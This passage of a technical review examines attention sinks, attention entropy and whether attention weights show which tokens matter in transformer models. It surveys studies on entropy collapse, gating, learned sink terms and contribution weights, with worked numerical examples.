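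Fesser and colleagues found both kinds of sink in DINOv2-G, a large image model. Most sinks in its early and middle layers had value vectors less than a fifth of the normal length, while many in the deeper layers had ones of normal length. Zeroing the value vectors of the first kind barely changed the model's final representation of the image, but removing the contribution of the second kind did change it. DINOv2-G has no causal mask, so the balance between the two kinds may be different in language models.

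In language models, the main evidence for informative sinks comes from Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*. They propose a mechanism called "catch, tag, release":

1. A group of tokens gives most of its attention to the same sink.
2. The sink's value vector adds the same component, or tag, to each of them.
3. The tokens carry the tag to later layers, where other heads can use it to pick out the group.

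A head in layer 3 of Phi-3 Medium had two sinks. The tokens' attention outputs formed two clusters, depending on which sink each token attended to, and a similar grouping was still visible in layer 17.

They also constructed a two-layer model that uses tags to average the numbers after a separator in a list. In the first layer, each number after the separator attends almost entirely to the separator and receives a tag. In the second layer, the last token spreads its attention evenly over the tagged numbers, which produces their average.

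The first-layer head looks dormant at the positions after the separator, with sink mass close to 1 and attention entropy close to zero. But the second layer could not find the right numbers without that head. The proof shows that a model can solve the problem this way, but doesn't show that it has to.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea less directly by compressing Phi-3 Medium to half its size with three different methods. The first preserves the structure in the weights that produces sinks, while the other two removed some of the sinks. The three compressed models had similar accuracy on MMLU when the prompt contained no worked examples. As the number of examples rose to five, the model from the first method became more accurate than the other two, as expected if tags help keep the examples apart. But the methods also differ in other ways, so the lost sinks may not explain the difference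 in accuracy.

The published version of this work, *Attention Sinks*, reports that probes can read information from the tags, such as whether a statement is true, but this does not show whether the model uses that information. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) used the attention that sinks receive to train a classifier to detect false output. The classifier relied mostly on sinks with large value vectors, which fits the view that these sinks are the informative ones.

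Zhang and colleagues apply their mechanism to sinks that arise later in a text, such as those on punctuation, and accept the earlier explanations for the first token. If this division is right, more attention on the first token usually means that a head is contributing less, while more attention on a full stop may mean that the head is marking a group of tokens for later use. A single total for attention on both kinds of sink would hide this difference.

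### What a difference in sink mass can show

Suppose a head puts 95% of its attention on the first token in prose and 20% in code, and in both cases divides the rest evenly among ten other tokens. Its total entropy is 0.31 nats on prose and 2.34 on code. If the first token's value vector is close to zero and the other ten tokens' value vectors have the same average in both cases, the head's output is about sixteen times as large on code. The model then uses this head on code but hardly uses it on prose, which is a real difference in processing.

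The head attends to ten content tokens in each case, so the higher entropy would still not show that it attends more broadly on code. For this head, one could correctly say that code makes it active, but not that code requires the model to "integrate more context."

Sink mass alone also can't show why a head became active. In OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set a threshold for first-token weight on each benchmark so that it marked 15% of heads as inactive. On MMLU, the marked heads were mostly in later layers and made up more than 60% of layer 23. On PIQA, many were in early layers, including more than half of layer 3. These differences don't by themselves show that questions about knowledge and questions about physical common sense rely on different layers.

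But the MMLU prompts contained five worked examples and were often about 3,000 tokens long, while the PIQA prompts contained no examples. The threshold needed to mark 15% of heads as inactive was 0.077 on MMLU and 0.265 on PIQA. A difference in prompt length would tend to produce such a gap, since in a separate test fewer heads passed a fixed threshold as a single text grew longer. When the researchers instead used the length of each head's output vector, the thresholds were nearly the same on both benchmarks (0.457 and 0.435), and so was the share of inactive heads in each layer. The prompts therefore probably account for much of the apparent difference between the tasks.

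To tell whether a head responds to the task or to the format, a researcher has to change one without the other. For the head in Llama 2, they could remove the line breaks and indentation from code, and lay out prose in short, indented lines. If the head became active on the reformatted prose, layout would be enough to activate it. If it stayed active only on the code, something about the content would have to be responsible. Zeroing the head on the original and reformatted versions of both the code and the prose would show where the model depends on it.

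## What is entropy collapse, and when does it affect a comparison?

Entropy collapse is a fall in attention entropy towards zero during unstable training. It can distort comparisons between different models, checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), or a base model and its fine-tuned version. It can't by itself explain why a single model with fixed parameters has different entropies on two tasks, because the model uses the same parameters for both, but it can make the difference look smaller.

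### A failure during training

Zhai and colleagues introduced the term "entropy collapse" in 2023 after tracking the attention entropy of each head while they trained models for images, speech, translation and text. In an image model, sharp dips in entropy coincided with swings in the loss. When they doubled the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, entropy fell to nearly zero and training failed. They also trained a translation model with 18 encoder and 18 decoder layers three times, changing only the random seed. One run failed, and its entropy collapsed.

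To test whether low entropy would make training unstable, they then lowered it by dividing every attention score by a temperature of 0.1 instead of the usual 1. This makes all scores ten times as large, so the softmax concentrates weight on the highest ones. They made this change at different points in a 100-epoch training run of an image model (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Making it at epoch 10, while the learning rate was still rising, drove the first layer's entropy to nearly zero and made training unstable. Making it at epoch 50 reduced entropy less, and the model recovered but ended up less accurate than one trained without the change.

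The size of the cut also mattered. At epoch 10, temperatures below 0.15 destabilised training, while milder cuts lowered entropy only for a time.

These experiments show that suddenly sharpening attention can destabilise training. They don't show that low entropy causes the instability, because changing the temperature also changes the gradients. Zhai and colleagues leave open whether entropy collapse is a cause. Even if it isn't, the two occur together, and this can affect a comparison of entropies. Two models with the same design and training data can differ in entropy because one had an unstable training run.

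### How large scores permit low entropy

Zhai and colleagues also prove how low entropy can go. Treat one query's scores for n tokens as a vector, and let σ be an upper limit on its length. This limit depends on the head's query and key parameters and on the size of the token vectors. Then

H(i) ≥ log(1 + (n − 1)β) + σ √(n(n − 1)) β / (1 + (n − 1)β)

where β = exp(−σ √(n / (n − 1))). Entropy reaches this minimum when one token scores about σ higher than all the others and the others have equal scores. With 100 visible tokens, the maximum entropy is 4.61 nats and the minimum is as follows.

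| Score scale σ | Minimum entropy (nats) | Weight on the top token at the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.53 | 7% |
| 5 | 2.48 | 61% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 99.6% |

A fivefold increase in the scale therefore lowers the minimum entropy from almost the highest possible value to almost zero, which is why collapse can be sudden. A large scale makes low entropy possible but doesn't guarantee it, since a query whose scores are all equal still spreads its attention evenly.

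The remedy that Zhai and colleagues propose, σReparam, controls this scale. It replaces each weight matrix W with

Ŵ = γ W / ‖W‖

where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm, the most that the matrix can stretch a vector, and γ is a learned number. The stretching then depends on γ alone, which tends to change more smoothly. In a translation model with 50 encoder and 50 decoder layers, all three standard runs failed and all three runs with σReparam succeeded. At 100 layers each, σReparam alone did not prevent failure.

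In the image model, σReparam kept entropy higher than standard training did, but entropy still fell steadily. Falling entropy is therefore normal during training, and it counts as collapse only when entropy falls towards zero and training is unstable.

### Sinks, rank collapse and loss of output diversity

An attention sink can also bring entropy close to zero in a model that works normally, so low entropy in a finished model is not evidence of a past collapse. The training record is the best way to distinguish the two, because it shows whether the loss became unstable as entropy fell. Without that record, researchers can check which token receives the attention weight. If that token has a very small value vector, a sink is the more likely explanation.

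In rank collapse, all tokens end up with the same representation, so the model can no longer tell them apart. Heads that spread their attention evenly push an unmasked model towards rank collapse, because every query receives the same average. Rank collapse can therefore occur when attention entropy is high. Zhai and colleagues say that rank collapse tends to make gradients vanish, while entropy collapse tends to make them very large.

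Entropy alone doesn't always separate these cases. It is zero when every token attends only to itself, and the tokens stay distinct. It is also zero when every token attends only to the first one, but then the head adds the same vector to all of them.

In reinforcement learning, "entropy collapse" usually means that a model's outputs lose diversity because the entropy of its next-token probabilities falls. The model becomes nearly certain of each token and gives much the same answer every time. A report of this kind of collapse is not evidence about attention entropy.

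### When the parameters differ

Suppose a researcher runs mathematics and history questions through one frozen model and finds an entropy gap of 0.3 nats. Whatever happened in training, the model used the same parameters for both sets of questions, so the gap must involve some difference between the prompts, such as their length, formatting or content.

This protection disappears if the researcher fine-tunes one copy of the model on mathematics and another on history. The copies have different parameters, and fine-tuning on either subject could have changed attention in ways unrelated to how the model handles that subject's questions. To separate the effect of the fine-tuning from the effect of the questions, the researcher would have to run both sets of questions through both copies.

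Checkpoints of a single model can differ too. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* trained models with 0.6 to 2 billion parameters and measured how unevenly activity was spread across the heads in each layer. It counted a standard head as more active the less attention weight it put on the first token. The imbalance grew early in training and then levelled off, so an early checkpoint and a final one would distribute sink mass differently on the same text.

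Fine-tuning changes attention sinks more in some models than in others. Gu and colleagues compared base models with their chat versions and found that the share of heads with a first-token sink fell from 97% to 88% in Mistral-7B but stayed at about 99% in Llama-3-8B. Sink mass could have changed even in Llama-3-8B.

Ordinary training settings such as weight decay, which shrinks a model's parameters slightly at each step, also affect sinks. In Gu and colleagues' small models, 15% of heads had a sink with no weight decay and 41% had one at a setting of 0.5, although the loss rose only from 3.72 to 3.80. Two models that predict text almost equally well can therefore differ greatly in how many heads have sinks.

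The training objective and even the random seed can have a similar effect. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* trained models of about a million parameters to look up a value in a text. The first token received 32% of the attention on average when the models also had to predict every token, but only 5% when they had to predict just the answer. Accuracy was about the same either way, though not far above what a model could get by picking a value from the text at random.

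The 32% is an average of three runs that differed only in their seed and had sink masses of 46%, 9% and 41%. Larger models trained for longer may vary less, but comparing one run per design can't rule out the seed as the cause of a difference.

### Floors and the size of a task difference

Attention heads with very low entropy on every prompt can show little difference between tasks, so they reduce the average difference across heads. Suppose a model has 100 heads, 60 with entropy near zero on every prompt and 40 whose entropy is 0.5 nats higher on mathematics than on history. The average over all heads differs by only 0.2 nats. In a second model with 10 heads near zero and the same 0.5-nat difference in the other 90, the average differs by 0.45 nats. The second model would seem to distinguish the tasks more than twice as strongly, although the difference in each responsive head is the same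 in both models.

A difference in entropy averaged over all heads therefore mainly reflects the heads whose entropy is not already near zero, and a small difference is weak evidence that a model treats two tasks alike. Reporting the difference for each head, along with the share of heads whose entropy is near zero, avoids this problem.

Even when no head has zero entropy, the overall size of the scores changes how large a task difference appears. For example, a head that can see 100 tokens might prefer one of them, scoring it 2 points above the others on task A and 3 points above on task B. The table shows how the apparent difference changes if a second and a third model have the same preferences but larger scores.

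| Size of all scores | Entropy on task A | Entropy on task B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.528 | 4.274 | 0.254 |
| 2.5 times as large | 2.512 | 0.443 | 2.069 |
| 5 times as large | 0.049 | 0.000 | 0.049 |

The difference first grows eightfold and then almost vanishes, so the size of a task difference in one model doesn't reliably indicate whether another model separates the tasks more or less.

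Training can also change how much the set of active heads depends on the text. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* found that in 2-billion-parameter models, activity was normally concentrated in much the same few heads for every dataset. When the training objective also rewarded dividing activity evenly among heads, the pattern varied more between datasets. A model trained with this objective could therefore show a larger difference between the same two tasks than an otherwise identical model.

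### Different attention designs in current models

Many recent models do not use the standard attention described so far. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* sorts them into three groups.

| Design | Examples | What happens when a head has little to add |
|---|---|---|
| Standard softmax | Llama 2 and 3, Qwen2, Qwen3 | Weight goes mainly to the first token |
| Learned sink term | gpt-oss, DeepSeek-V4 | Weight goes to an extra term that belongs to no token |
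| Gated attention | Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5, Qwen3.6 | A gate shrinks the head's output |

Models within a group can also differ in how they limit the size of the scores.

### Normalised queries and keys, and caps on scores

Developers often normalise queries and keys (QK norm) to keep training stable. This rescales each query and key to a standard length and then multiplies its entries by learned numbers. If those numbers are all 1 and a head's vectors have 128 entries, no attention score can exceed √128, or about 11.3. Entropy can still be near zero, because one token can score 11.3 while the others score −11.3.

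The best evidence on the effects of QK norm comes from Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation*. They trained 26 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on the same data, varying only a few design choices. Some used QK norm, as Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Olmo 3 do, and others omitted it, as Llama 3 does. On 100 long documents, the models with QK norm had lower attention entropy and less attention on the first 100 tokens, the study's measure of sink attention.

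Moving weight off a strong sink normally raises entropy, so this combination suggests that the remaining attention also became more concentrated. However, Bertsch and colleagues cite earlier work in which Yang and colleagues found higher entropy with QK norm, so the direction of the effect may depend on the model or the measurement. In either case, a difference in entropy between Llama 3 and Qwen3 could come from QK norm.

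Developers accept this change because QK norm can prevent training failures. Among the same models, every training run that normalised the output of each layer's components instead of the input failed without QK norm.

The study also varied sliding-window attention, in which some layers can see only the most recent tokens. In Olmo 3, three out of four layers see at most 4,096 tokens. The maximum entropy of these layers is 8.3 nats, compared with 10.4 for a layer that sees 32,768 tokens, so normalising entropy requires each layer's own window size. Bertsch and colleagues found less sink attention in the full-attention layers of models that used sliding windows, so the window also affects layers that don't have one.

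Another way to limit scores is a smooth cap, which replaces each score z with c tanh(z / c) and so keeps it between −c and c. Clipping methods instead shrink the query and key parameters during training when scores get too large. A smooth cap with c = 50 still lets one token score almost 100 above another, so it places no practical limit on how low entropy can go. Caps can still affect entropy by changing how the model develops, but measuring this effect requires matched models with and without the cap.

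### Gates

In gated attention, the head multiplies its output by a number g between 0 and 1:

output(i) = g(i) Σ a(i, j) v(j)

When g is near zero, the head adds almost nothing wherever it attends, so it no longer needs a sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* describes an experiment by Qiu and colleagues in which the gate reduced average attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8% in a model with 15 billion parameters. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (November 2026) likewise found that gating suppresses first-token sinks as they emerge in training.

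If a head spreads its content attention evenly over 50 tokens, reducing the sink mass from 46.7% to 4.8% would raise its total entropy from 2.78 to 3.92 nats, even though it still divides attention among content tokens in the same way.

Removing the sink afterwards doesn't make standard and gated models fully comparable, because their inactive heads look different. In a standard model, an inactive head usually puts most of its weight on a sink, so its entropy is low. In a gated model, an inactive head can spread its attention widely and have high entropy while its gate is nearly closed. Researchers therefore need to record the gate value g alongside the entropy in a gated model, much as they would record sink mass in a standard one.

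Knowing that a model is gated is also not enough to predict the effect on its sinks. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) found that gates remove sinks if the gates depend on the token's current representation and differ between heads. A gate that depended only on the token's identity left a sink ratio of 31.1%. In *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (Wang, 2026), a gate computed separately from each value vector left 7.1% of attention on the first token of a 124-million-parameter model, versus 6.0% without the gate.

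Training time may matter too. In the million-parameter models of *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, adding a gate lowered average sink mass only from 32% to 26%, well within the variation between seeds. Average entropy fell from 1.63 to 1.40 nats instead of rising. After 1,500 training steps, the gates were still mostly open, averaging 0.69, compared with 0.12 in the 15-billion-parameter model.

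### Learned sink terms

A learned sink term adds a number to the denominator of the softmax:

a(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / (exp(b) + Σ exp(score(i, m)))

Each head learns its own b. The weights on real tokens then sum to less than one, and the missing weight contributes nothing to the output. In 350-million-parameter models, Wang found that adding this term reduced attention on the first token from 11% to 0.7%, while the term received 53%. A researcher who measured only the first token would conclude that the sink had almost disappeared, although the term received more weight than the first token had before.

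The same thing happens in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Wang ran it on Wikipedia text and found that the sink term took 48% of the attention in layers with a sliding window and 34% in layers with full attention. The widely used Hugging Face software drops this term after the softmax, so the attention weights it returns don't sum to one. Applying the usual entropy formula to these weights gives neither the total entropy nor the content entropy.

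For example, suppose the sink term takes 48% of a query's attention and the rest is spread evenly over 50 tokens.

| Calculation | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| Returned weights as they are | 2.37 |
| Returned weights plus the missing 48% as a sink | 2.73 |
| Returned weights rescaled to sum to one | 3.91 |

The second value corresponds to the total entropy of a standard model, and the third to its content entropy. The missing weight is one minus the sum of the returned weights.

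Dropping the first token as well may remove real content. In six of the full-attention layers of gpt-oss-20b, the first token still received 9% to 17% of the attention. Its value vector was 1.1 to 2.9 times as long as a typical one, so these layers were probably using its content.

### Comparisons across models

Because of these differences, ranking Llama 3, gpt-oss and Qwen3-Next by attention entropy doesn't show how broadly each attends to a task. Ranking them by first-token attention doesn't show this either, since in gpt-oss most of the unneeded weight goes elsewhere and in Qwen3-Next a gate can serve the same purpose as attention to the first token. Content entropy makes the models more comparable but doesn't correct for QK norm, the size of the scores or the gates.

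Comparing the direction of a task difference is safer than comparing its size. If content entropy is higher on mathematics than on history in each of these models, their designs can't explain the gap, but features of the shared prompts still can.

Showing that a design choice itself changes attention requires models that differ only in that choice, such as those of Bertsch and colleagues, and preferably several seeds of each. Wang trained three seeds of each version and compared versions that shared a seed. At 350 million parameters, adding a sink term still lowered loss by anywhere from 0.001 to 0.027 nats, so with a single pair of runs Wang could have found either almost no benefit or a substantial one.

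## Do attention weights show which tokens matter?

Attention weights show which tokens a head can draw on, but they are an unreliable guide to how much each token affects the output. They are much more informative about ordinary tokens than about sinks. Attention entropy has the same weakness because it is calculated only from the weights. Whether or not two tasks differ in entropy, their heads may pass on much the same information or very different information.

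### The dispute of 2019

The argument over this question began with recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer. These networks read a text one word at a time and carry a running summary forward. In the models Jain and Wallace (2019) studied in *Attention is not Explanation*, a single attention layer then weighted the resulting vectors to classify the text or answer a question about it. Many researchers took the highest-weighted words to be the reasons for the model's prediction.

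Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. They used the gradient, which measures how strongly a small change to the word would change the output, and leave-one-out, which measures how much the output changes when the word is deleted. On IMDB film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradients averaged 0.37, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and the correlation with leave-one-out was about 0.3. On newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, both correlations were about 0.1.

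With a simpler encoder that processed each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65 on both datasets. Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent network caused the weaker results. Each of its vectors can hold information from the whole text, so the weight on one word's vector may reflect a mixture of many words.

They also searched for very different attention weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. In one negative film review, the original weights favoured the word "waste", but weights that favoured "was" produced the same prediction. They found such alternatives for many texts, though rarely for the medical records of patients with diabetes, which tend to contain a few decisive words.

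Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but disputed the second test. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without checking whether any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained a whole model to make the same predictions as the original with different attention. The new model succeeded on IMDB, but its weights differed less from the original's than Jain and Wallace's did.

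They then tested whether the weights carried useful information by giving them to a simpler model that processed each word separately. The table shows that model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1.

| Source of the weights | IMDB reviews | Diabetes records |
|---|---|---|
| Even weights | 0.863 | 0.404 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.888 | 0.699 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.905 | 0.753 |
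| Model trained to attend differently | 0.700 | 0.503 |

The original weights were the most useful on both datasets, so they were not arbitrary. On a third set of records, about anaemia, the alternative weights did just as well. Wiegreffe and Pinter also found that on two news datasets, a model with fixed, equal weights classified almost as accurately as one with learned attention. Those datasets can't show whether attention explains a prediction, because learned attention contributes so little to the model's accuracy.

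Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a reader, from a faithful one, which describes how the model reached its output. Attention weights can provide a plausible explanation that isn't faithful, but a claim that a model processes two tasks differently requires a faithful one.

Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, cites an objection by Neely and colleagues that correlation between measures is a poor test because it assumes that one of them is already nearly right. Jain and Wallace themselves say that gradients and leave-one-out scores are not the ground truth.

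### How far the results carry over to transformers

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that most of this debate concerned recurrent classifiers with one attention mechanism. Transformers have hundreds of heads in successive layers, and the evidence is mixed on whether the results transfer to them.

In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) shuffled the attention weights of trained models. Shuffling lowered accuracy by 5 percentage points in a recurrent model that classified film reviews, and by 41 points in a recurrent model that judged whether one sentence follows from another. They argue that attention over a single text can act as a simple gate on each word, while attention that compares two texts contributes more to the prediction. In BERT and a translation transformer, however, shuffling substantially reduced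 performance on every type of task they tried, including classifying single texts.

Shuffling attention weights does damage in transformers, so the pattern of attention matters. But shuffling also moves weight from sinks to ordinary tokens, which by itself would add unwanted content to the output, so the damage doesn't show that a token with twice the weight matters twice as much.

However, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that in a long enough text, infinitely many sets of attention weights give a head exactly the same output. If the value vectors are fixed and have d entries each, matching the output imposes d equations on the weights, and requiring the weights to sum to one adds another. With more than d + 1 tokens, there are more weights than equations. BERT's value vectors have 64 entries per head, so a 100-token text leaves at least 35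 independent directions in which the weights can change without affecting the output.

An attention head can produce the same output from weights with different entropies. For example, if three tokens have one-dimensional values of 0, 1 and 2, the output is 1 both with even weights and with weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The entropy is 1.10 nats in the first case and 0.64 in the second, but later parts of the model receive the same output from this head in both.

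The proof shows that a difference in entropy need not change the output. It doesn't show that the model's queries and keys could produce all these alternatives, which is much the same objection Wiegreffe and Pinter raised.

Brunner and colleagues propose removing the part of the weights that has no effect and studying the rest, which they call effective attention. In BERT's middle layers, this removed the peak of attention on [SEP]. Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, likewise found that effective attention is less associated with the separator. But effective weights can be negative, so Shannon's entropy formula doesn't apply to them directly. For texts of fewer than 64 tokens, they are the same as BERT's ordinary weights, so in a comparison of 40-token and 200-token prompts, the correction would change only the weights for the longer prompts.

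### A large weight on a short vector

A token with a large attention weight can contribute little if its value vector is short, as with attention sinks. Two long value vectors can also largely cancel if they point in opposite directions.

The table shows a head with three visible tokens and value vectors of two entries. Token A behaves like a sink.

| Token | Weight | Value vector | Weight × length | Share of summed lengths |
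|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | (−0.1, 0) | 0.08 | 28.6% |
| B | 0.1 | (1, 0) | 0.10 | 35.7% |
| C | 0.1 | (0, 1) | 0.10 | 35.7% |

The attention weights have an entropy of 0.64 nats, equivalent to attending evenly to 1.9 tokens. The shares in the last column have an entropy of 1.09 nats, almost the maximum of 1.10 for three tokens. The head looks focused on A if we go by the weights, but the amounts the three tokens add are about equal in size.

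In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) measured these weighted lengths in BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages. They first multiplied every value vector by the head's output matrix, which maps the head's result back into the hidden state. The marker tokens [CLS] and [SEP], full stops and commas had large attention weights, but their weighted vectors were generally short.

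A token's attention weight and the length of its vector partly cancelled for special tokens and punctuation. Their rank correlation was −0.69 for [SEP], −0.34 for [CLS] and −0.25 for full stops and commas. It was only −0.06 for all other tokens, so vector length did not systematically offset the weight for these tokens.

Common words had shorter vectors than rare ones, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between rarity and length, but their attention weights showed almost no such pattern. Vocabulary could therefore affect a comparison of tasks, because if one set of prompts contains more words like "the" and "of", its tokens could contribute in different proportions even if the attention entropy is the same.

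Kobayashi and colleagues also tested their measure by using a German-to-English translation model to match each English word with its German source, then comparing the matches with ones made by people. In the best layer, the attention weights alone were fairly informative, since choosing the source word with the highest weight gave an error rate of 29.8%. Choosing the one with the longest weighted vector reduced this to 25.0%.

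*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) found the same gap between weight and effect in newer models that process images and text together, though not in every type of layer. In models whose layers all use full attention, sinks within the image received 29% to 77% of the attention on the image, but the vector they contributed to the head's output was only 3% to 16% as long as that output. Removing this contribution hardly changed the output's direction. In Gemma-4's sliding-window layers, which can't attend to the sink in the text, the image sinks had value vectors of ordinary length, and removing their contribution changed the output's direction a great deal.

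Fesser and colleagues tested the role of value vectors in image models by swapping them. In heads with an inactive sink, replacing the sink's value vector with another sink's made little difference, but replacing it with an ordinary token's disrupted the model's representation of the image. The attention weight on the sink was large in both cases, but the effect of that weight depended on the value vector.

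### Contribution weights

Length alone can't show whether vectors reinforce or cancel each other. Cunningham and Muça Cirone add direction to the calculation. Their contribution weight for token j is

contribution(i, j) = a(i, j) × (|v(j)| / |output(i)|) × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the token's value vector and the output. (The value vectors here also include the output matrix.) The measure gives the share of the output's length, along its own direction, that comes from the token. It is positive if the token pushes the output in the direction it ends up taking, and negative if the token pushes against it. The contributions of all tokens sum to one. When several heads write to the same layer, the output in the formula can be the sum of all of theirs, and the contributions then sum to one over heads and tokens together.

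In the three-token example, the output is (0.02, 0.1). The contributions are −0.15 for A, 0.19 for B and 0.96 for C. Tokens B and C have equal weights and vectors of equal length, but A cancels most of what B adds. The output therefore comes almost entirely from C, which has a weight of 0.1.

To test whether contribution weights identify important tokens, Cunningham and Muça Cirone ran Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B on mathematics problems from GSM8K and on educational web pages. They ranked the tokens in each head by one of four measures:

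- the attention weight;
- the weight times the length of the value vector;
- the same product divided by the length of the layer's output;
- the absolute contribution weight.

They then set the value vectors of the highest-ranked tokens to zero and recorded how much worse the model's predictions became. If the measure is good, removing these tokens should do the most damage. In a second test they removed the lowest-ranked tokens, which should do the least damage.

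Contribution weights generally did best in both tests, and attention weights did worst. Adding direction helped more than adding length. In Llama-3.1-8B, contribution weights also allowed more tokens to be removed before accuracy fell on multiple-choice and other question-answering tests.

These tests left the sinks in place. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone allowed sinks to be removed, taking out the tokens with the highest attention made the models collapse immediately. They see this as a fault of attention weights, which rank sinks as the most important tokens. But by the rule of the first test, the best measure is the one whose top-ranked tokens do the most damage when removed, and here that was attention weights. The collapse shows that the models depend on their sinks. The main tests therefore support only the claim that, among tokens other than sinks, contribution weights are better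 than attention weights at identifying those that matter for prediction.

### How much of a contribution the attention weight explains

Cunningham and Muça Cirone also measured how well each factor predicts the full contribution weight in Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the percentage of variance each factor explains on web pages.

| Predictor | All tokens | First token | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
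| Attention weight | 5.5% | 7.9% | 44.9% |
| Weight × relative length | 48.9% | 15.7% | 57.9% |
| Weight × direction | 30.5% | 61.1% | 83.4% |
| Relative length × direction | 2.0% | 72.5% | 2.1% |

The attention weight explains very little of the variance for the first token, while length and direction together explain most of it. For other tokens, the weight explains more than any other single factor, and weight and direction together explain 83%. Results on GSM8K were similar, with 6.0%, 8.5% and 45.5% in the top row.

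The figure for all tokens is lower than for either group, probably because weight relates to contribution differently in each group. The first token has a very large weight but contributes little, so a single line fits both groups badly.

Direction depends partly on attention, though, because the output is a weighted sum and a token with a large weight pulls the output towards its own vector. Some of the variance that direction explains is therefore an indirect effect of the weights. The regressions also cover only one model.

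### The entropy of contributions

Contribution weights can't replace attention weights in Shannon's entropy formula. Contributions can be negative, and the formula takes the logarithm of each share, which is undefined for negative numbers. Contributions can also be greater than one.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone avoid this problem by taking absolute values and rescaling them to sum to one. In the three-token example, the shares become 11.8%, 14.7% and 73.5%. Their entropy is 0.76 nats, compared with 0.64 for the weights and 1.09 for the weighted lengths of the same head.

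Absolute values hide cancellation. Contributions of 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05 have the same absolute shares as contributions of 5, −4.5 and 0.5, so their entropies are equal. The contributions in the first set all have the same sign, while the two largest in the second set nearly cancel and leave a small output. Reporting the sum of the absolute contributions along with the entropy distinguishes these cases. The sum is 1 for the first set and 10 for the second, and anything above 1 indicates cancellation.

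For the two Llama models compared earlier, the average entropies show how much the choice of measure matters. All values are in nats.

| Quantity | 1B, all tokens | 8B, all tokens | 1B, without first token | 8B, without first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 1.40 | 1.21 | 2.42 | 2.61 |
| Weighted lengths | 2.15 | 2.30 | 2.39 | 2.58 |
| Absolute contributions | 1.71 | 1.79 | 2.14 | 2.27 |

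Weighting attention by the length of the value vectors nearly doubles the 8-billion-parameter model's entropy, from 1.21 to 2.30, but makes almost no difference once the first token is excluded. Removing the sink therefore makes most of the correction that weighting by length would, at least on average. Accounting for the vectors' direction still lowers the entropy by about 0.3 nats, so somewhat fewer tokens shape the output than the weights suggest.

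The smaller model has the higher value in only one of the six comparisons, the one that uses raw attention entropy with the first token included. This is further evidence that the sink produced that ranking.

### Sinks that oppose other tokens

Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that the direction of a sink's value vector matters as well as its length. Sinks are usually considered passive because their value vectors are short. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token's value vectors had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 with those of later tokens, while the later tokens' value vectors had a similarity of about 0.2 with each other. The sink's value vectors therefore point slightly against the direction that the later tokens' vectors share.

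Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, found the same opposition in five Llama, Gemma and Mistral models, with median similarities between −0.1 and −0.2. The sink's value vector was typically 5% to 30% as long as an ordinary token's.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone suggest that the sink removes unwanted content by opposing the other tokens' contributions. A head with nothing useful to add still gives small weights to many tokens. Those tokens' vectors point partly in the same direction, so their contributions add up, and the sink's contribution cancels part of the total.

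This changes how a head's output depends on its sink mass s. As before, let c be the average of the other value vectors, using their rescaled weights. The squared length of the output is

s² |v(sink)|² + 2s(1 − s) v(sink) · c + (1 − s)² |c|²

The middle term is negative when the sink's value vector points away from those of the other tokens. The next table assumes value vectors of length 1 for ordinary tokens and 0.2 for the sink, with the similarities reported for Llama. It also assumes that the rest of the attention is spread evenly over many tokens. For comparison, the table includes a sink with no value vector and one whose value vector is at right angles to those of the other tokens.

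| Sink mass | No value vector | At right angles | Opposing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

With a completely passive sink, the output shrinks steadily to zero as the sink mass rises. With an opposing sink, the output is shortest at a sink mass of 0.75 and then grows again, so it is as long at a sink mass of 1 as at 0.5. Cunningham and Muça Cirone observed this second kind of curve in Llama-3.1-8B. A sink at right angles also produces a minimum before 1, so the curve alone is not evidence of opposition, and the measured similarities are better evidence.

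The damage from shrinking the first token's value vector, mentioned earlier, doesn't establish what the vector is for, because a trained model may depend on any constant input it has always received. The evidence for drift is a plot of head outputs. When the sink's vector was set to zero, the weakest outputs moved into the range of directions typical of ordinary tokens. This fits the hypothesis but doesn't rule out others.

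The passive account still holds as a first approximation, since the first token in Llama-3.1-8B takes 71% of the attention but supplies only 14% of the contribution. However, the sink may cancel part of what the ordinary tokens have in common, so a head's output isn't simply what remains when the sink is ignored.

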